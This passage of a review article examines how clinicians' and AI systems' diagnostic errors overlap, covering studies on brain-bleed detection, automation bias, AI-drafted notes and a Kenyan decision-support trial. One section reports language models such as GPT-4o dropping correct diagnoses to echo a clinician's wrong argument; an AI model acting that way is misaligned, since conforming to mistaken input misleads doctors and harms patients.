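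The ratio to chance is also a questionable basis for the decision. An AI that got 30 percent of cases wrong, independently of the clinicians, would have a double-fault rate of 2.85 percent and stay within the limit, while the model in the example exceeds it with a rate of 1.5 percent. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough. But the model that fails their test was still right on 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors, which could be very useful. The ratio is a good warning against assuming independence, but the double-fault rate and the severity of harm to those patients seem a better guide to whether a tool is worth having.

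Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell table that compares a hospital's own unaided clinicians with a fixed language model. The available evidence comes from research studies, which measure overlap less directly.

### A study that found no shared misses

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with three commercial AI products that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Of 3,409 scans sampled from 67 Moscow hospitals, 1,101 showed a bleed. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the AI missed 45, but they never missed the same one. The researchers call this "complete complementarity" and conclude that radiologists and AI make errors through different mechanisms.

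Even if the AI and the radiologists made their errors independently, they would probably have shared no misses. The AI missed 4.1 percent of all bleeds, so it should have missed about 4.1 percent of the 12 that the radiologists missed, or 0.49 of a bleed. At that rate, there would be no shared misses about 60 percent of the time. The study's confidence interval for the overlap runs from 0 to 26.5 percent of the radiologists' misses, or up to 3 of the 12, and its upper end is more than six times the rate expected by chance. The study therefore cannot rule out a strong tendency for the AI and radiologists to miss the same bleeds, let alone establish that they tend to miss different ones.

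A larger sample would probably have contained some shared misses, because the radiologists and the AI tended to miss similar types of bleed. Three-quarters of the bleeds the radiologists missed were small, and a third were subarachnoid (in the space around the brain). Most of the AI's misses were subarachnoid bleeds or small bleeds near bone.

The radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports, although they didn't have to use it, so their readings were not independent of the AI's. Some may have caught a bleed because the AI marked it, and others may have accepted the AI's result when it missed one. The study had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it cannot separate these effects.

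The AI had flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and its output was available to them. The researchers say that the radiologists did not use the output, for unknown reasons. Their estimate of up to 100 percent sensitivity for the combination is what would have resulted from treating every case flagged by either the radiologist or the AI as a bleed. In practice, radiologists with access to the AI's output achieved 98.9 percent. Accepting every flag would also have raised the number of false alarms from 4 to 297, and a radiologist who had seen many wrong flags could easily start to ignore the right ones.

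The study could in principle have detected a shared miss, because two experts re-read every sampled scan, including those that both the radiologist and the AI had cleared. But the experts could see the radiologist's report and the AI's result, so they would have had to overrule two negative opinions to record a shared miss. The researchers also excluded scans on which the experts could not agree, and these are probably among the scans that both readers are most likely to get wrong. It would have been fairer to hide both opinions from the experts and keep the disputed scans.

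### Overlap in written diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians gave 40,762 answers, and five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Physicians could list one or more diagnoses, and each model listed five.

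A computer then pooled the answers. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, and points from more accurate sources counted for more. Adding one physician to any of the models improved accuracy, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this gain to physicians and models making different kinds of error. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was absent from its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of those. Physicians did considerably worse on these cases than they did overall, where they named the correct diagnosis 51 percent of the time. For the best model, the figures imply that physician and model both missed the diagnosis in about 24 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent if their errors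 had been independent. The ratio of these rates, about 1.4, exceeds the example limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues propose, but the pair was still more accurate than either alone.

Pooling worked despite this overlap partly because so many wrong diagnoses are possible. The medical vocabulary used in the study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two lists that both miss the right diagnosis need not contain the same wrong one. Physicians and models shared a wrong first choice less often than two models did. The lists therefore tended to agree more on right diagnoses than on wrong ones. When two readers are wrong in different ways, their disagreement can also prompt someone to look again. This can't happen in a yes-or-no reading of a scan, where two readers who are both wrong always agree.

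The result also suggests that, other things being equal, a second language model is a weaker check on the first than a physician would be. The size of the benefit in a real clinic is less certain. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the straightforward ones common in everyday practice. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and no one in the study had to decide what to do with the pooled list.

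Newer systems still fail on some of the same cases as physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. In those seven cases, even a perfect method of choosing among the leading diagnoses would have picked a wrong one.

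### When one reader sees the other's answer

In these comparisons of text cases, the clinicians and the models answered separately. In practice, one usually sees the other's answer, which can change how much their errors overlap.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI analyses a case first. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, the doctors answered first, using ordinary resources such as reference websites, then pasted the case and their own answers into the system. In both groups, the system could then produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with comments on each diagnosis.

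Doctors averaged 85 percent of the available marks when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent before they had AI help. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not reliably different from either group. AI help clearly improved doctors' scores in this trial, but there is no evidence that doctor and AI together did better than the AI alone.

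The earlier finding about repeated diagnoses comes from this trial. The AI listed all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. The 58 sampled cases covered only two patients. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The AI's instructions were to complete an independent analysis before considering the doctor's answers.

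A follow-up with other models had similar results. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on material from the trial. After the model saw the clinician's diagnoses, the share of its answers that overlapped with at least three of them rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent. The researchers also tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, where the share rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent.

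The models included the right diagnosis more often after seeing an expert's reasoning, and repeating a good clinician's list does no harm, but repeating a wrong one is dangerous. In one version of each case, Lopez and colleagues showed the model a clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis. If the list led the model to drop that diagnosis, the clinician and the model both missed something the model would have caught alone. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

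Models that resist bad arguments tend to resist good ones too. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97 percent of the time, and it always accepted a correction when it was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning on abandoned a correct answer only 6 to 7 percent of the time, but it accepted a correction in only 26 to 28 percent of cases. The more resistant model is probably the better second reader, because a clinician can still overrule it but gets no warning from a model that agrees with a wrong diagnosis.

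A simpler precaution is to get the model's answer before showing it the clinician's, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. If the clinician also writes down an opinion before reading the model's, neither influences the other. Lopez and colleagues also recovered the lost accuracy in the three models on which they tried adding a sentence saying that the clinician was unsure.

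Errors can still be correlated when the answers are kept separate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) recombined more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When one person and the AI disagreed, the decision went to a second person who had also judged the case without AI. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But the second person was right in 71 percent of disagreements when the AI was right, and in only 47 percent when it was wrong. Independent errors would not produce that gap. If anything, the second person should have done better when the AI was wrong, because the first person had got those cases right.

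## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Even a careful clinician who sees the AI's answer before deciding may give up a right answer for a wrong one. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases above, a clinician who always deferred to the AI would correct 80 errors and make 60 new ones. Deferring to an accurate system therefore reduces errors on average, but the clinician cannot tell from the screen which disagreements would lead to new errors.

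Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, such as treating an infection the patient doesn't have. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as clearing a mammogram on which the AI marked nothing. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and precautions can reduce it but not reliably remove it.

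### How a suggestion changes the reading

An AI reader might mark a harmless bend in a brain artery as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall that can burst. A radiologist working alone might have passed over the spot. With the mark on the screen, the radiologist starts by assuming it is an aneurysm and looks for reasons to reject that diagnosis. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer and adjust too little. An ambiguous shadow that the radiologist would otherwise have ignored now seems to support the diagnosis.

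A suggestion can also lead clinicians to stop searching too early. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to weigh all the information they have. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that comes close to observing this. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, but each reader also read the cases unaided, so the drop measures harm fairly directly.

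Clinicians come to trust an AI as they see it get cases right. If it is wrong once in 20 cases, a clinician who checks everything will confirm 19 right answers for each error found, and checking soon feels like wasted effort. A more accurate system makes this problem worse because its errors are rarer. Researchers who study automation bias often build this trust on purpose by starting with examples in which the AI is right.

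### Mammograms and brain scans

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues ran what became the best-known experiment on the subject. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

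Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists using a commercial AI product and false alarms it had actually produced. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, most often mistaking a looping vessel for one. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". Before they started, they saw five examples in which the AI had correctly found an aneurysm.

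| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | False-alarm sites rated certainly clear without AI | The same sites rated certainly clear with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

In the mammogram experiment, experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

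The fall from about 80 to 20 percent overstates the harm, though. Both figures come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. And suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the 40 test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. It's hard to say whether this high error rate makes the harm look larger or smaller than it would be in practice. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so radiologists using a more accurate product might follow each error more readily, even though they would see far fewer of them.

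In the aneurysm study, the effect was clear only among the three inexperienced readers, who had a year or less of training in reading brain scans. Each rated ten false alarms. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of these 30 ratings with AI, compared with 9 without it. They did not recommend more catheter angiograms, which are invasive and carry their own risks. The change among moderately experienced readers could be due to chance, and the most experienced readers showed no shift towards the AI.

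One possible reason the two studies differ is that readers can check a mark on an artery by looking there, whereas a suggested category gives them nothing in particular to look at. But the aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers, so their apparent resistance to wrong advice may not hold in a larger group.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69 to 100 percent, while their specificity fell from 81 to 66 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. A department might accept that exchange, since a missed aneurysm can kill. The study can't show what would happen with aneurysms the AI misses, because Kim and colleagues chose the scans based on what the AI had marked. Many readers worried little about the software's misses, assuming its makers had tuned it for high sensitivity. That confidence may be risky, judging by the breast-screening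 readers in the eye-tracking study.

All groups read faster with AI, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Some of that saving is the efficiency hospitals want, but some may come from readers skipping part of their search. Reading times alone can't separate the two. Readers told the researchers that having AI results promotes complacency.

Two of the radiologists gave a different reason for going along with the AI. They said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Better judgement would not prevent this error, because the doctor already doubts the advice, but clearer rules on liability might.

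These experiments carried no consequences for patients, and clinicians may accept wrong advice less often in ordinary care. But even simple, familiar software has led to needless treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians corrected most of the errors but accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

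### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors trained in AI would resist bad advice from a chatbot. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, about 12 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations.

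The doctors were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) as well as ordinary reference sources. Twenty-two doctors had access to unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

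Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the average score on those three cases fell by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. On the same assumption, the doctors still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62 percent of the cases with a planted error. Some of them presumably noticed the error, while others never opened the recommendation.

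Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop in doctors' scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information has this effect. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to bad information, but not that they are more vulnerable when it comes from a machine.

The trial cannot show whether doctors accept wrong advice more readily from an AI than from a human expert, because both groups had advice from the same chatbot and only its correctness differed. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same cases and the same wrong advice, but telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a human expert. If the AI label led to more errors, the excess would be automation bias in the strict sense. A third group should get the same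 cases with no advice. The comparison group in this trial had correct advice, so the 14 points include the loss of that help as well as the harm from the wrong advice.

Sánchez reports an experiment with the key part of this design. The researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection, although a single experiment does not rule out a modest difference.

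The choice of remedy depends partly on whether doctors trust machines too much or trust any confident advice too much. The AI Act requires overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a rule based on the assumption that the danger lies in trusting machines. If doctors are about as likely to follow confident advice from a colleague, a warning about machines addresses only part of the problem. AI could still do more of this harm in total than colleagues do, because it can offer an opinion on every case.

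### Doctors who could see the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors stop trusting an AI once patients' outcomes show it to be wrong. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to give each patient the treatment and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, since the treatment worked equally well in both groups.

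In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients recovered, compared with 20 percent of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

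| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. With so few to compare against, it was hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people give a treatment where they expect it to work, see many recoveries, and credit the treatment for them.

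But scarce evidence can't explain everything. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. About 8 of the 11 and 13 of the 19 would have recovered, so the physicians could have seen that the treatment made no difference, yet they rated its effectiveness in this group at 47.

Some of this error would occur without AI, because people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for the gap between the two ratings, about 19 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. That gap may not depend on the labels coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as AI-based, which further supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The new experiments had no group with labels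 from a human expert, so they can't measure how much attributing the labels to AI adds to the gap.

Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of it, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they may have assumed it had. In practice, doctors also have a patient's history and other tests to go on. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

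In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow its labels significantly more closely when choosing whom to treat. A hospital that wanted to identify the staff most susceptible to wrong advice would probably learn little from a questionnaire about trust, and would have to observe what staff do when the AI is wrong.

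### Checking text that AI has drafted

Language models increasingly draft documents, such as replies to patients, and doctors review the drafts before they go out. The doctor has to notice errors and omissions in prose that reads well.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The doctors could edit the drafts, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, they failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

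Four faulty drafts are too few to show which errors doctors tend to overlook. The figures also lack a comparison with replies doctors write themselves, which contain errors and omissions too. Still, doctors let through two of every three known errors, so their review was a weak check.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, October 2026), a randomised trial in a real children's emergency department, analysed 117 discharge documents. A language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted 58 of them, and the other 59 were assembled from standard templates. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly.

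One possible explanation for the difference, which the trial did not test, is that a doctor who has just treated a child is likely to notice a symptom the child never had, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can still look plausible. To take an invented example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either could appear in a list of past illnesses. In all, 20 of the 44 errors of these two types remained after the doctor's review.

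The assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the remaining errors were probably minor. The trial took place in one department and did not follow the children's later health. With only 58 AI-drafted documents, it could easily have contained no serious error even if about one in 30 such documents normally had one.

The discharge trial also shows that the amount of editing is a poor measure of safety, since doctors edited most drafts and still left 16 wrong abbreviations in place. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they did use, but that much editing doesn't show that they caught the errors.

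Light editing is just as ambiguous. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising summaries of 100 hospital stays changed 31.5 percent of the AI-written text and 44.8 percent of the physician-written text. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI's summaries were better. They may have been, but reviewers who accepted fluent prose too readily would produce the same figures. Telling good drafts from lax reviewing requires checking both the draft and the signed version against the patient's record and counting the draft's errors that remain in the signed version.

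### Which remedies work

Making clinicians more suspicious of AI is easy and may do no good. A remedy has to lower the share of wrong advice that they accept without lowering the share of right advice too much. The invented audit shows how these combine. Let *a* be the share of the 80 useful corrections that the clinician accepts, and *b* the share of the 60 harmful ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the number of wrong final decisions is then:

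errors = 15 + 80 × (1 − *a*) + 60 × *b*

The 15 are the errors that the clinician and the AI share. A clinician who accepts 90 percent of the useful corrections and 50 percent of the harmful ones makes 53 errors, compared with 95 for the clinician alone and 75 for the AI alone. If a stern warning cut both shares by 30 points, to 60 and 20 percent, the clinician would accept far less wrong advice, but total errors would rise to 59. If the clinician can't tell good advice from bad, *a* and *b* are equal and the formula reduces to 95 − 20*a*. This is never below 75, so the pair can't make fewer errors than the AI alone.

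*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial result. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases, but this time both groups received the flawed advice. To set expectations, one group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard benchmark. Each recommendation they received came with a traffic light and an accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

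The traffic light was more than a nudge, because it gave physicians new information about which recommendations to doubt, in effect the opinions of three more readers. The benefit may have come from those extra opinions rather than from physicians thinking more carefully. The light would still be useful to a hospital in that case, but its usefulness would depend on the quality of the models behind it.

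Errors that researchers plant in otherwise sound advice are probably easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. Zöller and colleagues found that two models shared a wrong first diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did. When all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green, which could make the physician less careful than having no light. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The next step would be to repeat the trial with the models' own errors.

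If an AI explained its advice, a clinician could in principle reject bad reasoning. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs: the AI's prediction with its confidence, or the same prediction with a heat map of the important regions, similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations to support whatever the diagnostic model had predicted, whether or not it was correct.

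Among 623 people without medical training who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, written explanations increased the influence of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 without one. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, written explanations would improve overall accuracy compared with the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. The improvement would come from people following the advice more often, not from getting better at spotting errors.

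The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time. With AI, that rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which covers the published version of the study, likewise reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, however, the 8-point gap between the two could easily be due to chance. Written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

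Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's errors, since wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence of resistance, because doctors who are right about one time in nine could not have become much less accurate even if they had accepted every wrong suggestion. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The experiments support the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts.

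Specialists may use explanations more effectively. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9 percent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Dermatologists know what a melanoma should look like and could compare the stated reasons with the image. The overall average doesn't show whether the explanations helped them reject wrong predictions or only accept more correct ones.

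**Training.** The 44 physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output, and many still followed the planted errors. But as Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. A trial that assigned the course at random and then planted errors would be a cheap way to find out. Judging from the radiologists, clinical experience seems to protect better than a short course, but it takes years to gain.

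**Recording one's own judgement first.** A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it at the start. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, but it made almost no difference to final accuracy in their study. Half of their participants judged each image alone and then saw the AI's answer, while the other half saw the answer first and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy under the two orders differed by 0.5 points among the public and 2 points among the doctors, both well within chance. Everett and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two orders.

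The recommendation rests instead on how many participants "deferred" to the AI, which was more common when its answer came first (by 19 percentage points among doctors who saw written explanations). But Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferring if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and each doctor saw only two or three such cases. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would still have about a three in four chance of being counted as deferring. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill, which may be why participants counted as deferring had lower scores before they saw any advice.

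When clinicians write down their opinion before seeing the AI's advice, they leave a record of what they thought without help, even if this doesn't make the final decision more accurate. A hospital can use these records to count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

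## Why clinicians reject correct advice, and whether AI does better alone

Clinicians also reject correct advice. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the AI was right and the clinician wrong in 80, and the AI can prevent those errors only if the clinician changes their mind. Some of the best evidence on how often clinicians change their minds in ordinary practice comes from Kenya, where a language model checked clinicians' notes as they typed them.

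### Correct alerts in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. The tool uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes in the background, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore its advice. From April to July 2025, 52 randomly chosen officers worked with the tool and 51 without it.

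A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Outright refusal can't account for most of these. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, officers followed at least some of the advice in the other 484. An officer might follow only part of the advice, for example by ordering the missing blood test but still prescribing the unnecessary antibiotic.

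The figure of 716 may overstate the officers' mistakes. The model had only what the officer had typed, and the panel presumably relied on the same records, but the officer was in the room with the patient. An officer might skip a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, and not record the reason.

Some of the reasons clinicians ignore good advice seem mundane. In the first version of Penda's tool, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), officers had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60 percent of visits, and Penda's reviewers noted many correct suggestions that officers had not taken up. The developers then considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable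 to take it back.

The tool also raised too many alerts. In early tests, it kept raising red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. These details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting all of them would have changed the officers' work more than Penda thought practical, so the developers made the threshold more lenient. Even so, 45 percent of visits triggered a red alert at the start of the 2025 study, and officers had to acknowledge each one in a pop-up before continuing.

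Psychologists also describe algorithm aversion, a more general tendency to distrust and override algorithms even when people know the algorithm is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In Kenya, officers left much of the tool's advice undone, but dislike of the tool probably explains little of this. Every officer with access to it who answered a survey by Korom and colleagues said that it improved the care they gave.

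### Fewer errors without clearly better outcomes

The main outcome of the Kenyan trial was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

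The raw rate was slightly higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups of officers worked in different places. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and only 9 percent of the comparison group's. If patients at such clinics fare worse for other reasons, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting is therefore sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance is weak evidence.

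The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues looks much more favourable. It covered 39,849 visits to the same network of clinics, and independent physicians rated samples of the notes for errors. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others for Penda. (In the later trial, OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two of the researchers hold Penda stock options.)

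The two studies are compatible. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that officers without the tool made a treatment error in about 55 percent of visits. Yet only about 2 percent of patients in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues had a treatment failure, so most errors must have done no harm that showed within two weeks. Even if errors caused every one of those failures, and 13 percent fewer errors meant 13 percent fewer failures, the rate would fall only from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a larger fall, from 20 to 10.

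Raters who work from notes can also mistake better notes for better care, because a tool that prompts officers to record more will make their notes look better even if they treat the patient as before. In the trial, reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness more highly, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear, since untreated high blood pressure causes harm over years.

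A trial large enough to settle the matter would be hard to run. Statisticians who advised the team estimated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

### Fractures that the software had marked

Radiologists also leave correct AI findings unused. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied a Budapest hospital that introduced BoneView, a commercial product that marks fractures on X-rays. Radiologists worked without it for two weeks in November 2023 and had the option of consulting it for two weeks in February 2024. The researchers ran the software on images from both periods, and a specialist in bone imaging set the reference standard.

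| | Radiologists without AI (November) | AI alone (November) | Radiologists with optional AI (February) | AI alone (February) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, counting fractures | 89.1% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
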